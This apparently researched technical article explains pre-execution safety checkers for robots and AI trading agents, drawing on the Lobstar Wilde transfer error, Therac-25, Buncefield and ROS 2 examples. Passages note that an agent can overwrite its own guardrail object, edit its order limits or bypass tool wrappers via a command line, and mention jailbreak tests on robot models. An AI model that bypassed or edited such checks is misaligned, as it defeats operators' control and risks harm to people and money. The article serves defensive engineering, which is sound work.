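# Safety checks before execution in robot controllers and trading systems

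## What a pre-execution checker is and how commands reach motors and markets

A pre-execution checker is a component that examines a proposed action and decides what happens to it before it takes effect. The action comes from a proposer, which may be an ordinary program, a learned model or an AI agent (a language model that can operate other software). The command path is the chain of software and hardware that carries the action from the proposer to a motor or a market, and the checker sits somewhere on it. Machine builders have long fitted interlocks, devices that make an action impossible unless stated conditions hold, because a blow from a robot arm is hard to undo. Trading firms limit orders for much the same reason, since an order is hard to undo once another party has filled it.

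A trading bot called Lobstar Wilde ran with no checker on its command path. Nik Pash, an OpenAI employee, built it in February 2026, gave it a wallet with $50,000 and, according to the comparison site Finder, told it to "make no mistakes". On 22 February, within three days of going live, the bot tried to tip a stranger on X and sent him its entire holding of a cryptocurrency that bore its name. The size of the loss depends on how one prices a token with few buyers. The bot's post, reproduced by ForkLog (2026), put it at "a quarter million dollars". Pash, writing as pashpashpash in *My lobster lost $450,000 this weekend*, gives roughly $450,000, and the OECD's incident record, *AI Trading Bot Accidentally Transfers Entire Crypto Holdings Due to Misinterpretation* (2026), gives $441,000. SolanaFloor reports that the recipient got only about $40,000 when he sold the tokens.

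No attacker was involved. According to Pash, the bot's session had crashed over a tool name longer than 200 characters, and he had to start a new one, which wiped the conversation. The bot learned from old transcripts that it used to buy a few hundred dollars' worth of the token and send it to someone begging in the replies. It didn't learn that its wallet already held 52 million tokens, five percent of the total supply, which the token's creator had allotted to it days earlier. A man then asked for 4 solana (about $320) to treat his uncle's tetanus. The bot bought about $300 worth of tokens, read the balance after the purchase instead of before, treated all 52 million as the purchase, and sent them.

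Even a crude rule like "no transfer above $1,000" would have stopped this transfer if its code took the number of tokens from the transfer and the price from the market. A rule that used the bot's own figure, which put the tokens' cost at about $300, would have let it through. Pash lists checking a balance before and after a transaction among the protections for people who run agents today. He adds that he knew all this and still made the oversight.

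### The four verdicts

A checker can pass an action, modify it, refuse it or stop everything. Control engineers call such a component run time assurance, and Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, describe it as a function:

$$u_{\text{act}} = f(x,\, u_{\text{des}})$$

Here $x$ is the state of the system, such as positions and speeds, $u_{\text{des}}$ is the proposed command, and $u_{\text{act}}$ is the command actually sent. The function must keep the state within the safety constraints and, as far as those constraints allow, keep $u_{\text{act}}$ close to $u_{\text{des}}$. Passing an action means setting $u_{\text{act}} = u_{\text{des}}$.

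The simplest modification is a clamp. If commands may lie between −1 and 1, then $\max(-1, \min(1, u))$ leaves 0.6 unchanged and turns 1.4 into 1. But a clamp ignores $x$, so it allows the same full speed beside a wall, where it is dangerous, as in an open hall. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour, which hasn't yet broken any rule but can no longer brake in time. A checker for moving machines therefore has to act while the machine can still be kept safe.

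When a checker rejects a command to a moving machine, another action, called the fallback, has to take over, because an arm or an aircraft keeps its momentum. Hobbs and colleagues describe a case from May 2016 in which a student pilot in an F-16 passed out in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The jet fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds, while a cockpit voice gave warnings and the instructor called three times over the radio. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System saved the pilot by rolling the wings level and pulling up, less than 3,000 feet above the ground. In this case a human proposed the commands, but the checker's design would be the same if software had proposed them.

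When the checker refuses a trading order, that order never reaches the market, but earlier orders and existing positions remain. Stopping everything is a broader verdict because it also covers actions that nobody has proposed yet. It brings the whole system to a safe state, such as a robot held still by its brakes or a trading account with no open orders and no way to enter new ones.

### From an instruction to a motor

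Suppose a warehouse worker tells a robot arm to put the blue bottle in the left tray. At this first step, the command is a sentence, and it belongs to whoever runs the site.

The sentence goes to a model, which in many robots is now a vision-language-action model. This kind of model takes text, images and information about the robot as input and outputs a series of robot actions (Construction Physics, *Understanding the AI That Drives Robots*). Lee (2026), in *How Google taught LLMs to control robots and started a robotics boom*, traces the approach to RT-2, which Google announced in July 2023. Google had trained a language model that also handles images to generate robot actions directly. The model turns the command into a short series of numbers, such as the gripper's target positions over the next few moments. The model's developer is responsible for this step.

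Models output commands in different forms. Understanding Robots' *OpenAI's Astra model is shockingly good at robotics* describes SayCan, a 2022 Google system in which a language model listed steps such as "obtain a rag" and left the movements to other software. The same article reports that GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's general-purpose model from September 2026, specifies exact gripper positions itself but pauses for seconds between movements. Anyone building a checker must first find out whether the model will propose high-level steps or exact positions.

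Motion software then turns gripper positions into a planned motion, which is a schedule of angles for every joint. This software usually belongs to the robot's maker, and otherwise to the integrator who installed the robot. The joint controller, also the maker's, compares each scheduled angle with the measured one and calculates how hard the motor should push, typically hundreds of times a second or more. The motor drive, often a bought-in part, then converts that figure into current in the motor's windings. Each step makes the command more exact but removes some of its meaning. The command that reaches the drive contains no information about bottles, trays or people, so the drive lacks what it would need to apply a rule about people.

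Different companies can own the two sides of this division. kv.by's *Google анонсировала ИИ-модель Gemini Robotics 2.5* reports a pilot in which a Google model controls Apptronik's Apollo 2 humanoids as they sort car parts for Mercedes-Benz. The three companies share one command path, and one of them must own any checker on it. Figure, by contrast, makes both its humanoids and the model that controls them.

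### From a strategy to an exchange

The proposer in a trading system is either a strategy program, which turns market data into orders by fixed or learned rules, or an AI agent that works from plain English. In *Robinhood just rolled out trading agents to millions*, Roberts (2026) describes seeing a demonstration with the instruction "Buy $200 of Ford stock." The instruction is the customer's, while the model that interprets it belongs to a company such as OpenAI or Anthropic.

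Most brokers have settled on the Model Context Protocol (MCP) as the way for an agent to act on their systems. The Decoder's *Robinhood lets AI agents trade shares and make credit card purchases* describes it as an open standard that lets an AI agent operate outside services on a user's behalf. The broker runs a server that offers a list of functions, and the agent calls one with values such as the stock, whether to buy or sell, and the amount. The agent cannot call a function through MCP if it is not on the list. EconoTimes' *Schwab Tests Trader AI Access While Barring Model From Moving Money* (2026) reports that Charles Schwab's pilot lets a trader's model connect but gives it no way to move money in client accounts.

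The call reaches an order system, which turns it into a full record of the account, symbol, side, quantity, order type and sometimes a price limit. Professional firms run their own order systems, while retail customers rely on their broker's, sometimes through an intermediary. Connect Trade (2026), for example, sells fintech firms a single MCP server that reaches more than 20 brokers. Each firm can set its agents to trade automatically or to wait for manual approval of every order.

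The broker's gateway then translates the record into the trading venue's message format, often the numbered fields of a standard called FIX, and sends it. The gateway is the last point the broker controls. The exchange matches the order with another party's order to make a trade. After that, reversing the trade also takes something away from the other party.

Lobstar Wilde's commands took a much shorter path. Pash had given the bot a wallet and direct access to trading protocols, so a transfer went from the model to the blockchain without passing through a broker, and it could not be reversed.

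### Three requirements from computer security

In 1972 the US Air Force wanted users with different security clearances to share one computer, and had to assume that some of them might be malicious. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) proposed a reference monitor. Each time a program refers to data, a device or another program, a mechanism compares the reference with a list of what the program's user may do. The study requires that this mechanism always be invoked, be tamper-proof, and be small enough to analyze and test completely. The same requirements apply to a checker on a command path.

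"Always invoked" is the requirement that system builders most easily break without noticing. Anderson argues that if the mechanism is suspended for some group of programs, those programs become part of the security apparatus and have to meet the same standard. By this reasoning, a support script that can send orders straight to the gateway is part of the checker, and so is a maintenance mode that writes directly to a robot's joint controllers.

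A checker is tamper-proof only if the proposer cannot change its code or limits. An AI agent that can write to the file storing its order limit can raise that limit. The data the checker bases its verdict on need the same protection, as the two versions of the $1,000 rule show.

Anderson illustrates the requirement that a checker be small with a Honeywell machine of the period, the HIS 635, and its operating system, GCOS III. The hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory. When the operating system acted for that program, for instance to read a file, it mostly ran with this confinement switched off, so the check was not always invoked. Treating the operating system itself as the checker would not have solved the problem, because at 200,000 to 300,000 instructions it was too large for anyone to analyse completely. Anyone who proposes using one large learned model to check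 another faces the same problem.

The 1972 design is not enough for motors and markets, because its list records only who may do what. Lobstar Wilde was allowed to send tokens but sent the wrong amount. A checker for physical or financial actions has to weigh the consequences of an action in the current state, and every piece of state it reads makes it larger and harder to test completely.

Anderson also warns that a system has little chance of becoming secure by retrofit, whereas Hobbs and colleagues present run time assurance as something that fits around any controller and needs no new verification when the controller changes. The two positions are compatible because an engineer can freely replace the component that proposes commands once every command must pass through the checker to reach the motor or the market, but closing all the other routes is hard in an existing system.

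### Safeguards of other kinds

Safety training changes what a model tends to propose. According to Google's figures, reported by kv.by, Gemini 4 Argon withstood 99.5% of attempts to trick it in a test made of disguised harmful requests for robots, compared with 82% for an earlier model. Despite that gain, about one attempt in 200 still works, in a test where an attacker can try again. Training reduces how often the checker has to refuse a command, but it doesn't guarantee that the next command will be safe.

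An instruction in a prompt is weaker still. "Make no mistakes" was only part of the input text for the model that misread the balance, and nothing in the command path forced the output to follow it.

Surveillance works on actions that have already taken effect. Robinhood sends a push notification for every trade an agent makes, and its support staff can compare what a customer asked for with what the agent did. Both help with the next trade or a dispute. Robinhood warns in its risk disclosure, quoted by The Decoder, that AI-driven strategies can be "difficult to monitor or stop in real time". Surveillance can still find patterns that a check on single actions misses, such as a slow drift over a thousand small orders.

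A system with a pre-execution checker still needs its other safeguards. Hobbs and colleagues say that run time assurance does not remove the need for some confidence in the primary controller, and that its guarantees fail when the real system differs too much from the mathematical model they are based on.

### Robots and brokers in 2026

Vision-language-action models are in use outside the laboratory, though not in great numbers. The robotics company Nomagic says its model runs in live warehouses and has halved the human interventions its robots cause, as Constantin (2026) reports in *Nomagic puts an AI brain into live warehouse robots*. Google claims a 96% success rate for the Apollo 2 robots in the Mercedes-Benz pilot. Unfamiliar places are harder, and Figure's humanoids completed 56% of household trials in 30 homes new to them, according to Market Business News' *Physical AI takes robots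 into factory pilots and home trials*. All these figures come from the companies themselves. The Market Business News article also puts the world's stock of industrial robots at five million in 2025, which includes conventional machines as well as any that run on the new models.

Agents spread faster in trading. The broker Public began rolling them out in March 2026 and opened them to all users in August, according to NerdWallet's *5 Brokerage Features We're Excited for in 2027*. In May, Robinhood let customers connect outside agents to a separate account through MCP, at first only for stocks. Public's rollout had begun earlier, though Semafor called Robinhood's a first of its kind for retail investors. Coinbase followed in June, and then the German broker Scalable Capital, according to The News International's *Your AI agent can now trade your money* (2026). By November, Schwab's pilot let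 a select group of clients prepare, place and manage trades through Anthropic's Claude "with the client in-the-loop", according to Charles Schwab's *Schwab Announces Platform Enhancements Including MCP Server to Connect Clients' AI Platforms* (2026).

The largest step came at the end of September, when Robinhood began offering built-in agents to all of its roughly 29 million customers, with a dedicated account and customer-set limits on trade size. A customer can also act as the checker by approving each order before it goes out. Roberts describes this confirmation as opt-in, but PYMNTS's *Robinhood Lets AI Agents Trade Without Customer Sign-Off* (2026), published two days later, says it is on by default and customers can turn it off.

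The number of approval requests will push customers to turn off order approval. Robinhood told Roberts that customers had opened over 150,000 accounts for agents since the spring, and that agents were making nearly 30 million transactions a day, or about 200 per account. Most of these are probably requests for data, since Schwab, a far larger broker, counted 10.7 million trades a day in the third quarter. But if only one in twenty were an order, the average customer would have to approve ten orders a day, some of them for strategies that run overnight.

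## What industrial safety interlocks established

A customer who approves every order does by hand what interlocks have long done automatically in factories. Engineers distinguish two kinds of interlock, permissives and trips. A permissive prevents an action until stated conditions hold. On a railway, for example, a signaller cannot clear a signal until the points ahead are in the right position and locked. A trip monitors a running process and forces it into a safe state when a measurement crosses a limit, as an emergency shutdown system does in a chemical plant.

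### A guard door and a fuel tank

The door in the fence around a robot cell is a common permissive. When a worker shuts it, a tag on the door meets a switch on the frame, and two separate contacts in the switch close. A safety controller, a small computer separate from the one that plans the robot's movements, reads both contacts and compares them. The worker then presses a reset button outside the fence, in clear view of the cell, to confirm that nobody is still inside. The safety controller lets the drives power the motors only after this reset, and the robot does not move until it receives a start command. If someone opens the door while the robot is moving, the contacts open and the same switch acts as a trip.

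Tank 912 at Buncefield, an oil depot in Hertfordshire, England, had a shutoff to prevent overfilling. According to *Buncefield*, the official account by the Competent Authority (Britain's safety and environment regulators), a gauge measured the fuel level, displayed it in the control room and was meant to set off three alarms in turn as the tank filled. An independent switch sat above the highest alarm level. If petrol reached it, the switch would automatically close the valves on the incoming pipelines and sound a final alarm.

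At 3:05 a.m. on 11 December 2005, the tank's gauge froze while petrol was still flowing in, so none of its alarms could go off. The switch also failed to react. By 5:37 petrol was spilling from the vents in the tank roof, and shortly after 6:00 the vapour exploded. More than 250,000 litres of petrol had escaped. The explosion injured over 40 people but killed nobody.

The switch failed because a padlock was missing. Technicians tested the switch by moving a lever, which then had to be padlocked in its working position. The supplier had not explained this to the installer, whose staff apparently took the padlock for an anti-tamper device and left it off. The British Health and Safety Executive's *Safety alert to operators of COMAH oil/fuel storage sites* warned that an unlocked switch of this type might not work in normal use even if it appeared to work during a test. A software checker with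 a test mode carries the same risk if someone has to remember to switch it back to normal operation.

### Four design rules

Process plants keep the safety function separate from ordinary control. IEC 61511, the industry's standard for safety systems, covers this separation. *Integrated and Separate?* (2017), guidance from a cross-industry group called The 61508 Association, gives five reasons for it. A fault in the control system is less likely to disable the safety system as well. Engineers can change the controls without touching the safety system, validate the safety system on its own, and restrict access to it more tightly. They also have less to analyse.

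The second of these reasons matters most when the proposer is a learned model. According to the 61508 Association, plants already change their control systems far more often than their safety systems. A developer may retrain a model every few weeks, and if the checker shares code with the model, the checker has to be retested each time.

The degree of separation varies. In the oldest designs, the two systems have separate computers, networks and engineering workstations, often from different suppliers. Newer designs connect separate controllers to a common network. A few run both functions in one controller, sometimes on one processor, and the Association considers independence harder to demonstrate in those designs. The separation also has to cover sensors, wiring, and valves or motors. If a checker runs on its own computer but relies on the proposer's object detections, only its logic is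 separate.

Another rule is that losing power or signal must put the system in its safe state. In a typical shutdown circuit, current flows during normal operation and holds a valve open against a spring. A cut wire, a dead power supply or a signal that the liquid level is too high stops the current, and the spring closes the valve. Robot brakes often work the same way, with power holding them off. In software, the checker can send a fresh permission at short, fixed intervals, and the drive can stop when one fails to arrive, so the robot stops if the checker crashes. The rule does not cover every fault. For example, a misplaced lever can disable a level switch while its wiring stays intact.

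Comparing two channels catches some of the remaining faults. If one contact in the guard-door switch welds shut, the other still stops the robot when a worker next opens the door. The safety controller detects that the two contacts disagree and can block a restart until someone repairs the switch. With a single contact, the weld would go unnoticed until the robot kept moving with the door open.

Finally, a restart requires a deliberate act. Shutting the door or draining the tank removes the reason for the stop, but the machine must not resume by itself because someone may be inside it.

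### Three ways to stop

The safe state of a machine depends on how it gets there. IEC 60204-1, the standard for the electrical equipment of machines, defines three stop categories:

- **Category 0** removes power from the motors at once. Friction and mechanical brakes bring the machine to rest, and its path during the stop is hard to control.
- **Category 1** uses the motors to brake in a controlled way and removes power once the machine has stopped.
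- **Category 2** also brakes under control but leaves the power on, so the motors hold the machine in position.

Category 2 allows the quickest restart, but a fault in the controller could make the machine move again. A safety function must therefore monitor the standstill and cut the power if the machine moves. An emergency stop must be category 0 or 1.

Many of these stops use "safe torque off", a motor drive function that blocks the power that creates torque but leaves the drive's electronics on. The drive applies it immediately in a category 0 stop and at the end of a category 1 stop. It does not brake the motor, so a spinning motor coasts, and a raised arm without a brake can fall.

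### How rarely a safety function may fail

Safety standards grade each safety function by how rarely it may fail dangerously, meaning in a way that leaves the hazard in place. IEC 61508, the general standard for electronic safety systems, uses safety integrity levels from SIL 1 to SIL 4. ISO 13849-1, for machinery, uses performance levels from PL a to PL e. SIL limits the probability of dangerous failure per demand if a dangerous situation calls on the function at most once a year, and the rate of dangerous failure per hour if it does so more often. PL also uses the hourly rate. The 61508 Association's *SIL Calculations* (2024) gives the per-demand range for each SIL, and a chart by the instrument maker PR electronics adds the hourly ranges.

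| SIL | Probability of failure per demand | Dangerous failures per hour | Matching PL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | $10^{-5}$ to $10^{-4}$ | $10^{-9}$ to $10^{-8}$ | none |
| 3 | $10^{-4}$ to $10^{-3}$ | $10^{-8}$ to $10^{-7}$ | e |
| 2 | $10^{-3}$ to $10^{-2}$ | $10^{-7}$ to $10^{-6}$ | d |
| 1 | $10^{-2}$ to $10^{-1}$ | $10^{-6}$ to $10^{-5}$ | c below $3 \times 10^{-6}$, b above |
| none | – | $10^{-5}$ to $10^{-4}$ | a |

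A checker in front of a learned model will usually need the hourly figures, because the model is likely to propose something dangerous more than once a year. The effect of a second channel is easier to see in the per-demand figures.

Take one channel, from sensor to valve, that suffers dangerous failures nobody notices at a rate of $\lambda = 10^{-6}$ per hour, or one in about 114 years. A technician tests it once a year, so $T = 8{,}760$ hours, and repairs any fault at once. A failure can happen at any time in the year and stays hidden for half a year on average. The average probability that the channel fails when needed is therefore

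$$\lambda \cdot \frac{T}{2} = 10^{-6} \times 4{,}380 \approx 4.4 \times 10^{-3}$$

or about one demand in 230, which lies in the SIL 2 band. Now add a second, fully independent channel, either of which can close the valve. The simplified formula that the 61508 Association takes from IEC 61508 becomes

$$2\lambda^2 \cdot \frac{T}{2} \cdot \frac{T}{3} = \frac{(\lambda T)^2}{3} \approx 2.6 \times 10^{-5}$$

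which is 170 times better and in the SIL 4 band. The result is a third higher than the square of the first figure because both channels are most likely to be faulty at the same time, just before the yearly test.

Real channels are rarely independent. Lightning, a shared power supply or a technician who makes the same mistake twice can disable both. Engineers write $\beta$ for the share of failures that hit both channels. With $\beta = 0.1$ the calculation is

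$$\frac{\big((1-\beta)\lambda T\big)^2}{3} + \beta\lambda\frac{T}{2} \approx 2.1 \times 10^{-5} + 4.4 \times 10^{-4} \approx 4.6 \times 10^{-4}$$

The second channel now reduces the probability of failure by less than a factor of ten, and shared failures account for 95% of what remains. Two copies of the same software share all their bugs. If such bugs caused every failure, $\beta$ would be 1 and the probability of failure would return to $4.4 \times 10^{-3}$, the same as without the second channel. Two instances of one language model that check each other's verdicts have the same weakness. To reduce shared failures, HSE recommends different technologies, independent utilities and physical separation.

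The 61508 Association also works through a complete shutdown system with three pressure sensors, redundant logic and two valves. Its probability of failure per demand is $1.29 \times 10^{-3}$, of which the valves contribute 81%, the sensors 18% and the logic less than 0.2%. These figures assume that yearly tests find every fault. With tests that find 85% of dangerous valve faults, 90% of sensor faults and 98% of logic faults, the system reduces risk by a factor of 295. With perfect tests and the same correction for failures shared among the three sensors, the factor is 717. So a builder who wants fewer hardware failures should look first at the sensors, the valves and the quality of the tests.

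These calculations cover only random hardware failures. The low figure for the logic does not include programming errors, which do not result from wear. IEC 61508 addresses these errors with requirements for how engineers specify, write and test the software.

### The Therac-25

The Therac-25 was a radiation therapy machine made by Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), which installed eleven of them in the US and Canada. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) recounts how the machine gave massive overdoses to six patients between June 1985 and January 1987. The earlier Therac-20 had mechanical interlocks and independent circuits that monitored the beam. For the Therac-25, AECL left these functions largely to software and decided not to duplicate all the hardware interlocks. One programmer wrote the software over several years, partly from routines for the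 older machines.

AECL's March 1983 safety analysis was a fault tree, a diagram that combines the probabilities of individual failures. It excluded programming errors on the grounds that extensive testing had reduced them. It gave the event "Computer selects wrong energy" a probability of $10^{-11}$ without justification.

On 21 March 1986 an operator in Tyler, Texas, typed "x" for X-rays when she meant "e" for electrons, then corrected the letter and started the beam. According to Leveson and Turner, one part of the program had already used the old entry to set the beam. It did not register her correction because it was setting the magnets, which took about eight seconds. Another part used the new entry to position the turntable, which moves the equipment for each mode into the beam's path. The software apparently had no check that the two settings matched. Later simulations indicated that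 the patient received 16,500 to 25,000 rads instead of the intended 180, in less than a second and over an area of about a centimetre.

The console displayed "Malfunction 54" and a treatment pause. The radiation had overwhelmed the sensors, so the console showed an underdose, 6 units of the 202 requested, when the patient had received an overdose. The machine required a deliberate act to resume treatment, but a single keystroke was enough. The operator was used to harmless pauses, so she pressed the key, and the machine fired again. The patient died five months later. Three weeks after his accident, the same sequence of keys gave a second patient an overdose that killed him within the month.

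The Therac-20 contained the same bug. At the University of Chicago, the physicist Frank Borger noticed that fuses and breakers tripped whenever new students began using the machine, and he traced this to the unusual ways they edited their entries. The Therac-20's independent circuits kept the beam from turning on, so the error was only a nuisance in Chicago, while in Texas it killed patients treated on a machine without that interlock.

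AECL's figures also delayed the discovery of the fault. After an overdose in Hamilton, Ontario, in July 1985, the company blamed a small switch, although its engineers could not reproduce the failure. It changed the design and claimed that this improved safety by "at least five orders of magnitude". When a patient in Yakima, Washington, developed burns that December, the hospital's staff ruled out the machine partly because of that claim.

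In January 1987 a different bug caused another overdose in Yakima. The US Food and Drug Administration then demanded a permissive interlock in hardware, which would confirm the turntable's position before the beam could start. AECL also added a trip circuit that shut off the beam after a single pulse of excessive radiation. Both would protect against bugs that nobody had found yet.

Leveson and Turner want engineers to treat software in a dangerous machine as a single component, and to design the system so that no single software error can cause a catastrophe. Thirty years later, Leveson observed in *The Therac-25* that software often controls the hardware backups that remain. A builder who relies on a hardware interlock beneath the checker should therefore find out whether the interlock works without the software it is meant to guard against.

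### The 2025 robot standard

ISO 10218 is the main safety standard for industrial robots. Its February 2025 editions replaced those of 2011. Part 1 of ISO's *Robotics* (2025) covers the robot as its maker delivers it. Part 2 covers the complete installation, including tools, workpieces and program, and is mainly for the integrator.

The new Part 1 gives each safety function its own heading. The functions include the emergency stop, speed monitoring, monitored standstill, limits on stopping time and stopping distance, and the restart interlock, which also has an annex on how to implement it. An engineer can define an input, a limit and a reaction for each function and test it separately. The functions stay in force whichever program produces the motion, including a vision-language-action model.

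The required reliability now depends more closely on risk. The 2011 edition had a general default of PL d with a two-channel structure. The 2025 edition divides robots into Class I and Class II, with different requirements for their safety functions, and includes a test of the greatest force that a Class I robot can exert. Part 2 has a 22-page annex on the performance requirements for safety functions and another annex with a worked example of finding the PL or SIL that a given risk requires. Similar installations can carry different risks, since a small hot metal bolt is harmful to handle and a large box of paper tissues is not. The integrator has to account for these differences in the risk assessment.

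ISO also moved most of its earlier specification on collaborative work, ISO/TS 15066, into Part 2. The standard no longer uses the term "collaborative robot", because only a whole application can be collaborative. For example, a low-force arm becomes dangerous when an integrator attaches a knife to it. The standard covers three ways for people and robots to share a space: the operator guides the robot by hand, the robot slows down or stops to keep a safe distance, or the system limits the force of any contact.

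Part 2 does not apply to consumer products or to service robots that the public can reach, so it does not cover Figure's household trials. Even in a factory, it does not cover the hazards that arise when a robot arm travels on a mobile platform. A company can still use the safety functions in a home robot, but the standard is written for places where the people nearby are working adults, and a home may also have toddlers.

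### Which rules carry over to trading

A trading firm can adopt most of these rules. A permissive for orders might require a recent price, a known position and a working connection to the broker. A trip might block new orders and cancel open ones once the day's losses reach a limit. The firm can keep the checker's code and limits separate from the strategy program, with different people responsible for each. If the checker crashes, the gateway should refuse orders until the checker is running again.

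The rule on restarts also holds for trading, and the Tyler accident is a warning about how to apply it. Whoever re-enables trading after a trip needs to see the trades and holdings in the broker's records, because the strategy program's own count may be wrong, as it was with Lobstar Wilde. Redundancy also works within the limits calculated above, but two checkers that use the same price feed will both accept the same wrong price.

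A category 1 stop is a better model for shutting down a trading program than cutting the power. If a firm just switches the program off, the orders it has already sent may stay at the exchange, where other parties can still fill them. In a shutdown modeled on a category 1 stop, the program cancels its open orders, waits for the exchange to confirm each cancellation and only then disconnects. An order can still fill while its cancellation is on the way, so the firm has to check its final position.

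Even after an orderly stop, a trading account keeps its holdings, and their value keeps changing. The firm could sell them, but that means new trades at whatever price buyers offer, and it does not restore the earlier state. Stopping a robot does not undo an injury either, but a robot at rest with its brakes on does no further harm, whereas an account with no open orders can keep losing money.

PL and SIL figures are of little use for an order checker. The failure rate $\lambda$ comes from experience with parts such as valves and sensors, which wear out. An order checker is far more likely to fail because of a wrong limit, a stale price or a case its programmers did not think of, and no table gives a rate for those. A firm that calculated a SIL from the reliability of its servers would repeat the mistake in AECL's fault tree.

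## Choosing where in the command path the check sits

An order checker with the right limit and a fresh price still fails if an order can bypass it. The checker's place on the command path largely determines how easily that happens and what information the checker has. Near the start of the path, it can read the instruction and the proposer's plan, but many other routes lead to the motor or the exchange. Near the end, few routes bypass it, but the command it receives contains little information about its purpose.

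### Places on a robot's path

Suppose a worker sometimes reaches into the left tray, where the arm in the earlier example has to put a blue bottle.

The earliest place to put a rule is the model's prompt, for example "stop if there is a hand in the tray". The instruction and the camera image give the model all it needs to apply the rule, but nothing forces it to do so. Anyone who can edit the prompt can delete the rule, and other text in the model's input can contradict it.

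A model often proposes high-level steps by calling functions such as `place(bottle, left_tray)`. A tool wrapper is ordinary code that runs before such a function. It can refuse objects and places that are not on a list, or check the output of a hand detector before the function runs. It can't test the arm's path, because the motion software hasn't planned it yet. The application's developer can switch the wrapper off, and so can an AI agent with permission to edit the code. An agent with access to a command line may be able to bypass the wrapper by contacting the robot directly.

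The next place is the middleware, the software that carries messages between the robot's programs. ROS 2 is a widely used open-source framework of this kind. Its programs, called nodes, exchange messages on named channels called topics. Suppose the model's node publishes planned motions on the topic `/arm/joint_trajectory`, and the joint controller reads them there. An engineer can rename the topic for the model's node alone when starting it:

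```
ros2 run arm_model policy --ros-args \
  -r /arm/joint_trajectory:=/proposed/joint_trajectory
```

The model's messages now go to a topic that the joint controller doesn't read. A checker node picks them up and publishes acceptable ones on the original topic:

```python
class Checker(Node):
    def __init__(self):
        super().__init__("checker")
        self.state = None
        self.out = self.create_publisher(
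            JointTrajectory, "/arm/joint_trajectory", 1)
        self.create_subscription(
            JointState, "/joint_states", self.save_state, 1)
        self.create_subscription(
            JointTrajectory, "/proposed/joint_trajectory", self.check, 1)

    def save_state(self, msg):
        self.state = msg

    def check(self, motion):
        if self.state is None:
            return                      # no measured position, no motion
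        if within_limits(motion, self.state):
            self.out.publish(motion)
        else:
            self.out.publish(hold_position(self.state))
```

This checker receives every joint angle with its timing and can also subscribe to camera data. The motion message itself doesn't include the fact that the gripper is holding a bottle.

Even after the topic is renamed, another program can bypass the check by writing to `/arm/joint_trajectory`, because any node on the network can publish on any topic by default. The ROS 2 security tools, SROS 2, can prevent this by giving each node a certificate and a signed list of the topics it may use. Only the checker's list should allow it to publish on the arm's topic. The tools stay off until an engineer sets `ROS_SECURITY_ENABLE=true`. The engineer should also set `ROS_SECURITY_STRATEGY=Enforce`, because otherwise a joint controller whose credentials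 are missing starts anyway, without protection. The standard joint trajectory controller also accepts motions through an action, a separate interface that the permissions have to cover too. Whoever administers the computer can change all of these settings.

The robot maker's controller receives commands from every source, including the teach pendant, a handheld panel that a technician uses to move and program the arm. It measures the joint angles, so it can limit speed and reach no matter which program sent the command, but it usually has no camera image. The integrator sets the speed and reach limits, often protects them with a password, and can remove them.

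The safety-rated controller or drive comes last. It reads door switches, laser scanners and position sensors, and it can stop the arm or cut its torque. Disabling it takes a separate password or a change to the wiring. Many safety controllers display a checksum that changes with their settings, so an inspector can notice an edit. A scanner that covers the tray would stop the arm for the worker's hand even if every earlier check had failed, but it would also do so for a cardboard box.

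### Places on the path to an exchange

If confirmation is left to the model, whether customers are asked to confirm an order depends on which app they use. When Coinbase tested how AI apps place orders through its MCP server, Claude showed a preview and asked for confirmation in the chat, while ChatGPT placed the order in one turn. Claude's desktop app refused most of the orders that its web version placed. Coinbase also lets agents buy market data, and it warns customers who set a research budget in the prompt that "an instruction to the agent is not a server-enforced session spending limit".

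A check in the strategy code has access to the reason for a trade, so it can refuse an order that contradicts the plan, but it has no record of orders that other programs send from the same account. The developer, and sometimes the proposer, can switch it off. *Unbounded Losses, Unchecked Inputs* (Wang and Saxena, 2026) describes an open-source agent, OpenProphet, that keeps every guardrail in one object, which the agent can overwrite with a single call.

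A firm's order system handles the orders of all its strategies, so a check there can add them up and refuse an order that is harmless by itself but would take the firm over its limit. However, the order system doesn't receive the reasons behind the orders, and the check misses anything a trader enters on the broker's website. The firm's technical staff can also switch the check off.

The broker's gateway handles those manual orders as well. Customers can't turn off the broker's own rules, and in the United States SEC Rule 15c3-5 requires brokers to have some. For example, Alpaca's MCP server forwards option orders without confirmation, but the brokerage behind it rejects uncovered ones, meaning options sold without the shares, cash or second option that would limit the seller's loss. This rule protects every agent on the platform, including carelessly written ones. But a gateway can't check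 whether an order matches what the customer meant. Coinbase reports that weaker models may order ETH-USD (ether priced in dollars) instead of ETH-USDC (ether priced in a dollar-linked token), and the size and price of such an order can look normal.

The exchange can refuse any broker's order if the size or price is absurd, and no customer can switch that check off. But the exchange usually has no access to what the customer holds elsewhere, so it can't tell whether an order of ordinary size is too large for that account.

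A blockchain transfer doesn't pass through a broker or an exchange, so the last place to check it is at the digital signature that authorizes it. MetaMask, a maker of crypto wallets, simulates each transaction before signing and estimates its value in dollars. If the transaction takes the customer over a 24-hour limit, the customer has to confirm it with a second login factor. A step like this would probably have stopped Lobstar Wilde's transfer, unless the bot also held the second factor.

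### An audit of 26 options agents

In October 2026, Wang and Saxena of Texas A&M University reported on the safeguards in AI agents that trade options. They found 765 projects through six GitHub searches, narrowed these to 468 with a keyword filter, then read those and kept the 215 that qualified. They also reviewed brokers' documentation and the research literature.

They scored 26 systems in detail, including all eight broker interfaces they had found, both academic systems, and all seven qualifying open-source projects with at least 20 GitHub stars. They added nine less popular projects to cover designs that the others lacked, so those nine can't be used to estimate how common a safeguard is.

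The scoring covered 18 safeguards. A system got full marks for a safeguard only if code, configuration or platform policy enforced it outside the model. It got partial marks if the safeguard was optional, if it was an instruction to the model, or if the agent could clear it by itself. Wang and Saxena also recorded the worst loss each system's documented orders could cause under the most permissive settings an operator can choose.

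| Group | Systems | Can place orders | No mandatory human step | Unbounded loss possible | Limit outside the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broker interfaces | 8 | 8 | 6 | 6 | 3 |
| Open source, 20 stars or more | 7 | 7 | 7 | 5 | 1 |
| Open source, fewer stars | 9 | 7 | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| Academic | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| All | 26 | 22 | 17 | 13 | 10 |

A loss is unbounded if, for example, an agent sells someone the right to buy shares at a fixed price without owning the shares, because it may then have to buy them at any price. Half of the systems can put an account in this position.

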